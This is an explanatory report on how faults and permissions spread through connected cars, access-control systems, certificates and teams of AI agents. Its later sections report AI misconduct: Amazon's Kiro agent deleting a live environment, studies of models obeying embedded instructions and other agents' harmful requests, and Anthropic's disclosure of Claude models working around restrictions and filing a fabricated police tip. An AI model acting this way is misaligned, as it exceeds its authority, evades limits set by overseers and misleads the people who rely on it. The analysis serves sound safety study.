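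*Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off at a simulated roundabout. The researchers divided the area into cells and estimated which were occupied. Six cars sharing data could see 86% of the area, compared with 24% for one car, and found 94% of the occupied cells in view, compared with 82%. But only 87% of the cells marked as occupied really were, down from 94% for one car.

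Their method merges the cars' reports as if they were independent. It avoids the loop between A and B because each car contributes its own observations and the calculation starts afresh at every step. Errors with a shared cause would still distort the result. If each car is right 90% of the time, one report that a cell is occupied raises the probability from 50% to 90%, and a second raises it to about 99%. If the same reflection of sunlight caused both cameras' errors, the second report should have added almost nothing.

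### Does sharing still prevent collisions?

A falsely detected object in a car's lane may cause the car to brake, and the cars behind may brake even harder, but a false detection in an empty field is harmless. In *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how perception errors affect driving by connecting four perception-sharing systems to a self-driving program in a simulator. The simulated car shared perception with roadside units that had laser scanners. They used only routes that the program could complete without a violation when its perception was perfect.

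They then delayed the shared data by half a second to a second, or added an error to the partner's position of up to 0.6 metres in each direction and 0.6 degrees in angle. Their reported collision rates correspond to the following numbers of routes out of 19.

| What the partner shared | Normal conditions | Delayed data | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| List of detected objects | 5 | 7 | 6 |
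| Partly processed data (F-Cooper) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Partly processed data (V2X-ViT) | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Nothing | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Under normal conditions, all four systems that shared perception had fewer collisions than the car driving alone. When there were errors, three of them did worse than driving alone in at least one test. In one case, the car detected a pedestrian hidden behind an obstacle and stopped when there was no error. With a position error, it put the pedestrian in the wrong place, failed to slow down in time and hit them.

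The object list, which the American and European standards use, never led to more collisions than driving alone. But the differences were only one to three routes, so chance could explain them. The position errors were also much smaller than car A's 10 metres. The results are better evidence that sharing can do harm than that any one method is safe.

### How a bad message becomes a report

Connected cars can check the messages they receive for errors and report the sender. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an association of carmakers and suppliers, describes the industry's main design for this in Europe in its white paper *Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021).

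The receiver first checks whether each message is plausible, such as whether the speed is possible for a car. Other checks compare successive messages from the same sender, or look for two senders that claim to occupy the same space. The receiver can also predict a sender's next position from its last position and speed, and compare the prediction with the next message.

These checks work best on sudden errors. If a car's reported position jumps 10 metres between two messages a tenth of a second apart, the implied speed is 100 metres a second, and the message fails the check. If the error instead grows by 10 centimetres per message, it reaches the same 10 metres in ten seconds but adds only 1 metre a second to the apparent speed, which is well within what a car can do.

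An improved version of the checks accounts for the uncertainty stated in the sender's message. Each check returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. This makes false alarms less likely when a sender reports that its position estimate is poor, but it doesn't help when the sender's software hasn't detected the problem.

If the results look suspicious enough, the car sends a misbehaviour report to a central authority when it next has a suitable connection. The report contains the messages and other evidence, so the authority can repeat the checks. The authority compares reports from many cars and classifies the sender as genuine, faulty or malicious. This happens too late to protect the first car to receive the message, which has to decide by itself whether to act on it.

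There is limited evidence on how often such systems catch accidental faults or wrongly flag working cars. The consortium wrote in 2021 that field tests had started but had not yet produced enough results. The usual test data also don't separate faults from attacks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses a common benchmark called VeReMi, which labels a constant position offset as a "falsification attack" and late messages as a deliberate delay. A faulty satellite receiver or an overloaded processor could produce the same messages. A detection rate on these data therefore measures how well a program recognises certain patterns, but not whether it can distinguish faults from attacks.

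False alarms matter because working cars greatly outnumber faulty ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cars are faulty, and a detector catches 95% of them but flags 1% of the others. It flags 95 faulty cars and 999 working ones, so more than nine out of ten flagged cars are working. Requiring reports from several cars on several occasions before flagging a car would reduce the false alarms, but a faulty car would keep sending bad data for longer.

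More elaborate detectors may not solve this. In the simulations the consortium describes, some machine-learning methods were slightly more accurate than fixed rules but took about 800 times as long to compute. The white paper favours well-calibrated rules for the first deployments.

### What to do with an honest but faulty car

The authority's strongest measure is to withdraw a car's certificates, so that other cars ignore it. In the scheme the consortium describes, the authority revokes an attacker's long-term certificate, which a car needs to get new short-term ones. If a car is faulty, the authority suspends its long-term certificate while the manufacturer and the certificate authority investigate.

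Both measures work slowly because the car can keep using the short-term certificates it has already loaded. The white paper also describes a faster method, in which the authority broadcasts an order that makes the car's security chip delete its certificates.

Silencing a faulty car also blocks its useful messages. If car A's satellite receiver has failed but its brake sensor works, its message that it is braking hard is still useful. Without any messages from A, a car approaching a blind corner has no warning that A is there. It would be better to reject only the data that the fault affects, but the receiving car would need to know which part had failed.

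*CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stage between trusting a car and banning it. Each car compares the objects it receives with what its own sensors detect, and votes for or against the sender. Votes against a car can quickly move it from "trusted" to "untrusted". Other cars then stop using its data for driving but continue to check it, so the car can regain trust if its fault goes away. A car is banned only after votes against it in two separate periods. In city-scale simulations, the system reduced the number of bad messages that got through by a factor of 230 on average compared with other approaches, but blocked about four times as many good ones.

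The system treats faulty and malicious cars alike, since either can cause an accident. That is reasonable for deciding whether to brake, but less so for deciding whether to ban a car. A car with a working receiver could collect votes against it in separate periods just because it drives down the same street of tall buildings every day. Voting also requires both cars to see the same place. B most needs reports about places it can't see, but if it can't see behind the truck, it can't vote on whether A was right about the pedestrian there.

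5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) argues that remedies should be fair and proportionate, and lists options from software updates to limits on certificates. It also notes that no standard yet specifies which remedy fits which fault. For accidental faults, telling the owner probably helps most. An owner can't repair a receiver without knowing it has failed, and a suspension without notice would only hide the fault from other cars.

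### What safety standard was the sender built to?

Even when car A works as designed, its data may not meet car B's needs. Under the ISO 26262 standard, carmakers rate safety functions from A to D on a scale called the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, with stricter design and testing rules at higher levels. If car B brakes hard because of a message from car A, that message becomes part of a safety function, but a different company built car A.

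5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (2025) gives the example of an adaptive cruise control sensor that measures distance and speed straight ahead. Its blind spots to the side don't matter for cruise control, but they could be dangerous if another car uses the same data to stay in its lane. When the sender reports no objects in an area, the receiving car also needs a way to distinguish whether the sensor found nothing there or couldn't detect anything there.

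The designers of the Cambrian signalling at least knew the safety level of their restrictions server, but car B has no safety level for car A, because A's certificate doesn't show how carefully its maker tested the camera software.

5GAA considers it unrealistic to solve this in the obvious way, by having A send a full description of its sensors, the conditions they were designed for and how its software works, because the description could be far larger than the sensor data and could help someone identify and track the car. Carmakers also don't want to reveal trade secrets or accept liability for what they say about their data. Because cars regularly change their short-term certificates to protect privacy, a receiver would also have to collect the information again after each change.

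The white paper suggests that the authority approving a vehicle model for sale could assess it once and issue a certificate stating its safety level. The car would send this certificate, or just a code for its class, instead of the details. Carmakers, regulators and testing bodies would first have to agree on the classes and who may issue the certificates.

A certificate of this kind describes the car as it left the factory. It can't show that fog has reduced the camera's range or that a minor collision has knocked the radar out of line. 5GAA considers whether a sender that detects such a fault should stop transmitting or continue and include the state of its components in each message. It prefers the second option because the recipient can then decide what the data are still good for and tell a faulty sensor from a broken radio link. This works only for faults that the sender detects. Car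 A's software had not detected its 10-metre error, so its messages would have reported a working receiver.

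## How do permissions end up allowing what nobody intended?

A car's certificate lets it send messages, but the receiving car still decides whether to brake. Programs inside a company often have stronger permissions, such as the right to overwrite or delete another program's files, and the receiving computer carries out a permitted request at once. It checks that the requesting program has permission, but often doesn't check on whose behalf the program is acting. A request can therefore destroy data that the person behind it had no right to change.

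### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns written code into a form the computer can run. The compiler was stored in a system directory, along with a file where it recorded which language features people used. To let it write to this file, staff gave it a permission called a "home files license", which covered every file in the directory, including the company's billing records.

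Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy gives no motive, and choosing that file by accident would have done the same damage.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| May this customer run the compiler? | Yes |
| May customers choose the file for debugging output? | Yes |
| May the compiler write to the billing file? | Yes, because the file is in the compiler's directory |
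| May this customer write to the billing file? | No, but the operating system didn't check |

The last check didn't happen because the permission was attached to the compiler rather than to the request. The compiler wrote statistics with Tymshare's permission and debugging output with the customer's. When it tried to open a file, it could not indicate which permission it was using, and the operating system accepted either.

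Better checks inside the compiler wouldn't have solved this. If it had refused to write outside the customer's directory, it would have blocked customers with good reasons to write elsewhere. It could have refused to write to a list of sensitive files in the billing file's directory, but somebody would have had to update the list whenever a new one appeared. Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when staff added the license, and to notice this they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

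Tymshare then added a command that let a program choose between its two permissions, but some programs needed more than two. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, until Hardy needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s to write them down.

### Three programs and a table of orders

When programs call other programs, more steps separate a person's request from any damage it causes. Suppose an analyst is allowed to read a company's table of orders but not change it. She asks a reporting program for a summary and, without much thought, names the summary "orders". Her request then passes through three programs.

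| Who acts | Permission | Reason for the permission | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Read the orders and run reports | She studies sales | Names her report "orders" |
| Reporting program | Request working tables | Reports need somewhere to put partial results | Requests a working table called "orders" |
| Preparation service | Have the storage manager create and delete tables | It clears away old working tables | Asks for an empty table called "orders" in place of any existing one |
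| Storage manager | Delete any table | It looks after the whole database | Deletes the company's order records |

The storage manager checks the preparation service's permission and finds it valid. It would have refused the analyst, but the request doesn't include her name.

Each permission looks reasonable to the team that grants it, but permissions can combine to allow actions nobody intended. If a company has 50 services and each may call five others, they can form up to 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 chains of three services. A team that reviews only its own service's five permissions sees a small fraction of these chains.

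### Why no general check exists

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can determine for every system, from its permissions, whether anyone could ever obtain a right they shouldn't have.

A table can represent the permissions in a system, with a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights, rows or columns. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give anyone else the right to read it.

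A right "leaks" if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell of the permissions table that didn't contain it before. Leaks aren't always bad, since sharing a file counts as a leak. To find the harmful ones, the administrator first removes from the table everyone who is allowed to grant the right and is trusted not to misuse it, then checks whether the right can still leak.

The proof shows that these simple commands can imitate any computer program. It uses a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a row in the permissions table, and the symbol in that cell becomes a right that the row holds over itself. Ownership rights link each tape cell to the next. Another right marks the machine's current position and state. Each rule of the machine translates into one or two commands, and when the machine needs more tape,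 a command creates a new row. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary machine will reach its final state, so none can determine whether an arbitrary right can leak.

The theorem leaves room for procedures that work on restricted systems.

| Restriction | Can a procedure always decide? |
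|---|---|
| None | No |
| Commands never remove anything | No |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes |
| Commands never create rows or columns | Yes, but it may take impractically long |
| The specific rules of Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

The second row comes from a later paper by Harrison and Ruzzo, summarised in Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. The last row comes from the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*.

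Harrison and colleagues argued that if each command makes only one change, the shortest route to a leak has a limited length, because each useful command adds a right that a cell was missing. For *g* kinds of right, *s* users and programs, and *o* objects (counting users and programs as objects too), they put the limit at *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 commands. A system with 5 kinds of right, 10 users and programs, and 100 objects would need at most 5,556 commands. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found that the original analysis of this case wrongly assumed that removing rights makes no difference, and they corrected it. The case has little practical use, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes.

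Administrators therefore have to keep the rules simple enough to analyse. Cloud permissions that let programs create new programs and grant them rights are among the hardest to analyse.

A clean result from such an analysis wouldn't have protected the order records either, because no right leaked. The analyst never obtained the right to delete them. Harrison and colleagues do show how to represent indirect access, using a command that briefly gives a user a right and then removes it. The analysis would then find the leak, but somebody would first have to notice that the analyst could delete tables through the three programs and write a command for it.

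### Smaller permissions

The oldest remedy is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user should have only the permissions their job requires. The compiler needed permission to write to one statistics file, not to a whole directory. The preparation service needed permission to delete only the tables it had created. If it had been limited to those, the storage manager would have kept the order records.

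Systems don't always offer permissions that small. Lecture notes from the University of Pisa give the example of a web server on Unix. To let the server open port 80, the standard entry point for web traffic, an administrator has to run it with powers that also let it wipe the entire file system.

Least privilege also doesn't distinguish between the two parties a program works for. Hardy notes that the statistics file needs protection too. Even if the compiler could write only to that file, a customer could still name it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler would overwrite the statistics.

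Permissions for AI agents are also harder to choose in advance. Tymshare's staff could have listed the files that the compiler needed, but when an engineer tells an agent to find out why a service is slow and fix it, nobody knows yet which permissions the task will require, so the easy choice is to grant many.

### Permission that travels with the request

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and permits its holder to use it in a certain way. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. The compiler would hold a separate capability for the statistics file and would have to specify which of the two it was using each time it wrote. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it by typing the file's name.

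Ordinary operating systems already have something close to this. When a program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, which slides from the University of Texas at Austin describe as a handle to a specific open file. If the customer's session opened the output file and passed the descriptor to the compiler, the operating system would check the customer's permission when it opened the file.

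In the table used by Harrison and colleagues, each row lists one program's capabilities, and each column lists who may use one object. The full set of rows contains the same permissions as the full set of columns. Capabilities change which of a program's permissions apply to a given request, information that was missing at Tymshare.

Hardy reports that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than the alternatives, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. He had expected them to take up a lot of storage. Hardy worked for the company behind one of these systems, KeyKOS, so he is describing his own company's product. He also warns that adding capabilities to a conventional system, the kind most companies have, sometimes combines the disadvantages of both.

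### Tokens that can only shrink

A capability is useful across a network only if a program can pass on less than it received. Macaroons, a kind of access token that Arnar Birgisson and colleagues at Google presented in 2014, make this possible without a call to the server that issued the token. They depend on a keyed hash *H*, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the storage manager issues a token to the reporting program, and keeps a secret key *K*:

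- *s*₀ = *H*(*K*, token's identifier)
- *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "only tables in the analyst's workspace")
- *s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, "only until 5 pm")

The reporting program receives the token with *s*₀. It adds the first restriction, computes *s*₁ and passes on the text of the restriction with *s*₁ but not *s*₀. The preparation service can add a time limit in the same way, producing *s*₂. It can't remove the first restriction, because that would require *s*₀, which it can't work out from *s*₁. When the token comes back, the storage manager uses *K* and the listed restrictions to repeat the calculation, compares the result with *s*₂ and checks that the request meets every restriction.

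Given this token, the storage manager would refuse to delete the order records because they aren't in the analyst's workspace. But macaroons don't require anyone to add a restriction. If a hurried programmer passes the token on unchanged, the recipient gets all its powers.

### A record of who acts for whom

Token exchange puts the missing name back into the request. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published the method in 2020 as RFC 8693. It works in four steps:

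1. The reporting program holds a token that identifies the analyst.
2. It sends this token to a login server, along with a token that identifies the program itself.
3. The server checks both and issues a new token, with the analyst as the "subject" and the reporting program as the "actor".
4. If the preparation service later exchanges this token for another, it becomes the current actor, and the reporting program moves to a list of earlier ones.

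The storage manager would then receive a token containing the analyst's name and could apply a rule that nobody may use a program to delete what they couldn't delete directly.

RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the analyst, so the receiver can't tell that a program is acting for her. Even when a token lists every actor, the standard requires receivers to base their decision on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. A company therefore couldn't follow the standard and also refuse deletions whenever an AI agent appears among the earlier actors. The list would still help staff work out afterwards what happened.

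### Zero trust

Many companies used to check programs carefully at the edge of their network and much less inside it. Under zero trust architecture, a program isn't trusted just because it is inside the network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a policy engine that decides on each access request and an enforcement point that carries out the decision. The decision can also depend on the state of the device and whether the request fits the requester's usual behaviour.

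This would limit how far a stolen password or a misdirected program can reach. In the example, though, all three programs are what they claim to be and have permission for the call they make. A zero trust system would still approve each call after checking it more thoroughly, unless its policy also considered the analyst's rights.

Suppose the person who names her report "orders" is the database administrator, who has the right to delete the table. Least privilege leaves her that right because her job requires it. She can pass on a capability for the table. A macaroon limited to her tables covers it, token exchange correctly records that the request came from her, and the policy engine confirms her identity, so the order records are deleted. These methods compare a request with rules that somebody wrote earlier, and those rules don't cover whether the company still needs the records or has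 a backup.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

A program can have permission to do something it shouldn't, as happened in a disruption at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers use to explore their cloud costs. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

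Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. The disruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and no customers had enquired about it. The Decoder adds that the region is one of two in mainland China. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

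The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because Amazon explains how the deletion was possible and the newspaper's sources explain why it happened. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, so Amazon is right that the permission was a separate fault. But an engineer fixing a small problem in a live service would probably look for a less drastic solution. Outsiders can't settle this because Amazon's postmortem is internal. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it gives no figures.

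Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about a second incident. Employees described an earlier outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said this incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its public reply, it called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

If Kiro had had its own role, with permission to change the environment but not delete it, the system would have blocked the deletion. But engineers sometimes replace an environment on purpose, and an agent that could never do so would be less useful to them. Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which adds a second person's judgement to the permission rules.

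The question came up again in March 2026, after more incidents at Amazon. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference was gone by the meeting they were written for. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause. It blamed its own systems for letting a team's error have a "broader impact than it should have". By that account too, a permission or a missing limit increased the effect of an ordinary mistake.

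### Identities for agents

An agent that uses an engineer's permissions also acts under the engineer's name, so it's hard to tell from the logs which of them acted. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked for comments on a concept paper about identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The paper discusses how to identify an agent, limit what it may do and link its actions to the person responsible. It considers existing methods such as zero trust and OAuth, the family of standards that includes token exchange. The same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a broader initiative on standards for agents.

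The IETF's WIMSE working group has been developing identities for "workloads", or running programs, since 2024. The IETF's OAuth group is drafting "transaction tokens", which would carry the user's identity and the purpose of a request through a chain of internal services. In March 2026, engineers from several companies submitted a draft called *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which proposes treating agents as workloads and combining existing standards instead of writing a new protocol. The draft has no official standing and lapses after six months unless the engineers renew it.

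One advantage of the conservative approach is that companies already run much of this software. It would give Kiro its own name and role. It doesn't solve the harder problem of how to write a role for a program whose next action nobody has specified. Stating a purpose in a token helps only if the receiver can judge whether deleting an environment serves that purpose. Agents can also misunderstand one another in ordinary language and send a properly authorized request for the wrong thing.

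### Ericsson, 6 December 2018

Permissions that last too long allow unintended actions, but ending them too soon also stops intended ones. On 6 December 2018, mobile networks in several countries failed. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) identifies the main cause as an expired certificate in two versions of the company's software for a core network node that keeps track of phones and sets up their data connections.

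The Japanese operator SoftBank lost its 4G service nationwide from 1:39 to 6:04 pm. According to SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018), all its Ericsson packet switches malfunctioned, in both Tokyo and Osaka, and the same software failed at the same time at operators in 11 countries. Phone traffic surged onto the older 3G network, which then had problems too. The Japan Times (2018) reports that people couldn't call for an ambulance or report a fire. According to Packt, 30 million customers of the UK operator O2 were affected.

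Having two switching centres protects a network against a fire or a power cut at one of them. It didn't protect against this common-cause failure, because the switches in both centres contained the same certificate with the same expiry date. Staged release would have caught Cloudflare's bad file, but it wouldn't have helped here either. SoftBank had been running the software for nine months, and every switch would have failed when the certificate expired, no matter when it had received the software.

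At 1:39 pm the switches were still the same machines, with the same owner, doing the same job. Whoever issues a certificate guesses how long its contents will stay true and sets the expiry date accordingly. The receiver enforces that date even if the guess was wrong. SoftBank restored service by returning to the previous software version.

### Certificates that last 47 days

Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates of the same general kind. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, approved a schedule that cuts the maximum lifetime of these certificates from 398 days to 47. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstentions. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it.

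The ballot's first argument is that a certificate describes the facts as they were on the day it was issued. A company may later sell its web address or lose control of its private key, and the longer the certificate lasts, the more likely it is to be wrong. Revocation should deal with this but often doesn't. Somebody has to notice the problem and revoke the certificate in time, and the browser then has to check the certificate's status with another server, which may be slow or fail to respond. An expiry date requires neither step, since the browser only has to compare it with the clock.

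The table applies Helme's dates to a made-up company that has 500 certificates, uses each for its full lifetime and misses one renewal in a thousand. The third column assumes that the facts change at a random point in a certificate's life and that nobody revokes the certificate.

| Issued from | Maximum lifetime | Average time a wrong certificate stays valid | Renewals a year | Missed renewals a year |
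|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | 459 | 0.5 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | 913 | 0.9 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 1,825 | 1.8 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 24 days | 3,883 | 3.9 |

Wrong certificates disappear more than eight times as fast, but the company also has more than eight times as many chances to take its own website offline. To keep outages at one every two years, it could miss only about one renewal in 7,800. Hardly anyone could do that by hand, and the Forum expects the change to encourage automation. Renewing every month or so also keeps the process in working order, a benefit the table leaves out, whereas a yearly renewal may fall to someone who has never done one.

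Automation needs to leave people enough time to notice when it fails. If a program renews each certificate after two-thirds of its lifetime, staff have about 130 days to notice a failed renewal before a 398-day certificate expires, but only about 16 days for a 47-day one.

### Standing access or sudden loss

Companies face the same choice with the passwords and tokens that programs use internally. They can grant standing access, which lasts until somebody removes it, or just-in-time access, which a program receives for one task and then loses. O'Reilly cites two 2026 surveys by companies that sell access-control products. In one, 91% of 500 US security practitioners said that at least half of their privileged access was always on, and only 1% had fully introduced just-in-time access. In the other, 74% of organisations said that programs and AI agents need standing access to meet uptime targets,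 and 59% said they had no workable alternative.

The vendors have an interest in describing this as a problem, but the organisations' concern about uptime is reasonable, because just-in-time access makes every task depend on the service that grants access. If that service fails, otherwise healthy programs stop within minutes, and the engineers who could repair it may need the same service to log in. Cloudflare's staff had a similar problem in November 2025.

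Access can also end early. In October 2026, the certificate issuer GoDaddy revoked 404,607 website certificates over policy errors, affecting some Gibraltar government sites among others, according to Ahmed (2026), in *GoDaddy Revokes 404,607 SSL Certificates After Policy Errors*. Mozilla's incident record, *GoDaddy*, describes certificates that didn't conform to the issuer's own published policy, and a companion record covers delays in revoking them. Industry rules require revocation within 24 hours in some circumstances, so a website may have only a day to replace a certificate meant to last for months. A company that can renew automatically at any time is better prepared for this than one that renews on a fixed date.

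Forgotten certificate renewals still seem to happen at the largest companies. Microsoft confirmed an outage of its 365 email service on 31 August 2026, and Born (2026) wrote in *EX1464935* that the error messages suggested an expired certificate. This is a blogger's interpretation, not Microsoft's finding.

Operators can reduce the harm from a sudden loss of access without making access permanent. An operator can issue the new credential well before the old one expires and accept both until then. It can give machines that back each other up different expiry dates, so that Tokyo fails a week before Osaka and staff have time to react. Software can also raise an alarm for some weeks before it refuses an expired certificate. If the certificate protects a link between two of an operator's own switches, a few days of tolerance after expiry may be safer than cutting off emergency calls. For a web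 address that has changed hands, the same tolerance would let the previous owner keep impersonating the new one.

Overlap between old and new credentials works only if the new one reaches every machine in time. Microsoft plans to replace the certificates behind Windows Update during 2027. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* that computers that haven't installed certain updates by then may stop receiving security fixes. Computers left switched off or set to refuse updates are most at risk, and once they miss the change, the usual way of repairing them no longer works.

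## How do errors travel between AI agents?

A team of AI agents can buy the wrong thing because one agent made up a number and the others used it, even if every agent has its own identity and a valid permission for each action. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of earlier research, points out that one agent's output often becomes another's input, so errors can grow and are hard to trace. The ARPANET's nodes had the same problem, but they exchanged numbers in fixed positions, whereas AI agents mostly exchange ordinary language.

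### Messages without a format

When messages have a fixed format, as between ARPANET nodes or connected cars, the receiving software can at least reject impossible values. But if a planning agent receives the sentence "the filters need replacing about once a month", software has no field or range to check. The sentence is also ambiguous, since "the filters" could mean every filter in the building or only one model.

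*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) describes a trade-off between precision and range in the vocabulary agents share. Each word in a small vocabulary can have one precise meaning, as long as sender and receiver use the same version, but the agents can't express much with it. A large vocabulary lets them explain themselves at length but doesn't guarantee that they mean the same thing. The argument is theoretical, though it fits engineering practice. Signalling protocols use small vocabularies because their designers know in advance what the machines will need to communicate, and nobody knows that about an agent with an open-ended task.

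Ordinary language also mixes data with instructions. A well-designed database program keeps them separate, so it won't treat the customer surname "Delete" as a command. A language model receives its instructions, other agents' messages and the text of web pages as one long sequence. If a researcher agent copies a supplier's page that includes "order by Friday to keep this price", the planner may treat Friday as the company's deadline. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) by placing harmless instructions in text that a model was only supposed to process. None of the models reliably separated instructions from data.

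An agent may also give another agent's request more weight than a user's. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci et al., 2025) tested models with requests that they should have refused. In the first version of the study, 7 of 17 models complied when the request came directly, and 14 complied when it came from another agent. The difference was much smaller in a revised version with 18 models, where 17 complied with direct requests and all 18 complied with requests from another agent.

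Uncertainty tends to disappear when one agent summarises for another. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Some models turned limited findings into broader claims in up to 73% of cases, and the odds of such a claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human ones. Asking the models for accuracy made the problem worse. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for newer ones may differ.

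### One invented number, three agents

Suppose a company has 200 ventilation units and asks a team of agents to order a year's supply of filters at $40 each. The manufacturer recommends a new filter every 90 days, or about four a year per unit, but the researcher agent fails to find the page with this recommendation.

| Agent | What it receives | What it produces | A check that could have caught the error |
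|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | A request for the replacement interval | "Probably about 30 days, going by similar models" | Require a source for this model, and search the source for the figure |
| Planner | The researcher's note | "Replace every 30 days: 12 × 200 = 2,400 filters" | Refuse to plan large purchases on an estimate |
| Purchasing agent | The plan | An order for 2,400 filters, costing $96,000 | Compare the order with last year's 800 |

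The researcher guessed but said so. The planner did the arithmetic correctly but left out "probably" and the reason for the guess, so the plan doesn't show the purchasing agent that the number is based on a guess. The order form accepts 2,400 because it is a positive whole number, and the cost is within the agent's $100,000 spending limit. As a result, the company pays $64,000 for 1,600 filters it doesn't need.

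If each of three agents introduces an error in 5% of jobs and nobody corrects it, about 14% of jobs will contain at least one error. A check after each agent that catches 80% of that agent's errors reduces this to about 3%. A single check at the end that also catches 80% of errors gives the same result.

That last result overstates how well the final check works, because it assumes that errors are as easy to catch at the end as at the start. Anyone reading the researcher's note would see the word "probably" and know what to look up, but the order contains only a quantity. Comparing it with last year's order would still expose the error, but a company buying filters for a new building has no earlier order to use.

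### A witness who didn't exist

Agents also send information to systems outside their own team, where the receiver knows even less about them. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed a series of things that its Claude models had done on real websites without anyone at the company intending it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

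- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching pages

The company describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

On 18 July, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. It came to a page about an unsolved homicide, with a Philadelphia police form for tips from the public. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing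 someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description.

| Question | Evidence available to the police website |
|---|---|
| Is the form filled in correctly? | Yes, there is text where a tip belongs |
| Who sent it? | None in the form: the name and contact fields are empty, as Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports |
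| Did a person write it? | None in the wording, which an anonymous witness could have used |
| Is it true? | Only the page itself, which has no description for anyone to match |

Car B at least had assurance that the message it received came from an enrolled car, but the police website had none about who sent the tip. The most useful evidence was the mismatch between the tip and the page. A program could have compared the two, though a real witness might have read a description in a newspaper.

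The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That prevented harm here, but marking a tip as spam is different from finding it false. If the website rejected it because the contact fields were empty, it would also reject tips from witnesses who are afraid to give their names. If the tip had reached an agent that summarises tips for detectives, the summary might have read "a witness saw someone matching the description near the scene", leaving out the word "may" and the fact that no name was given.

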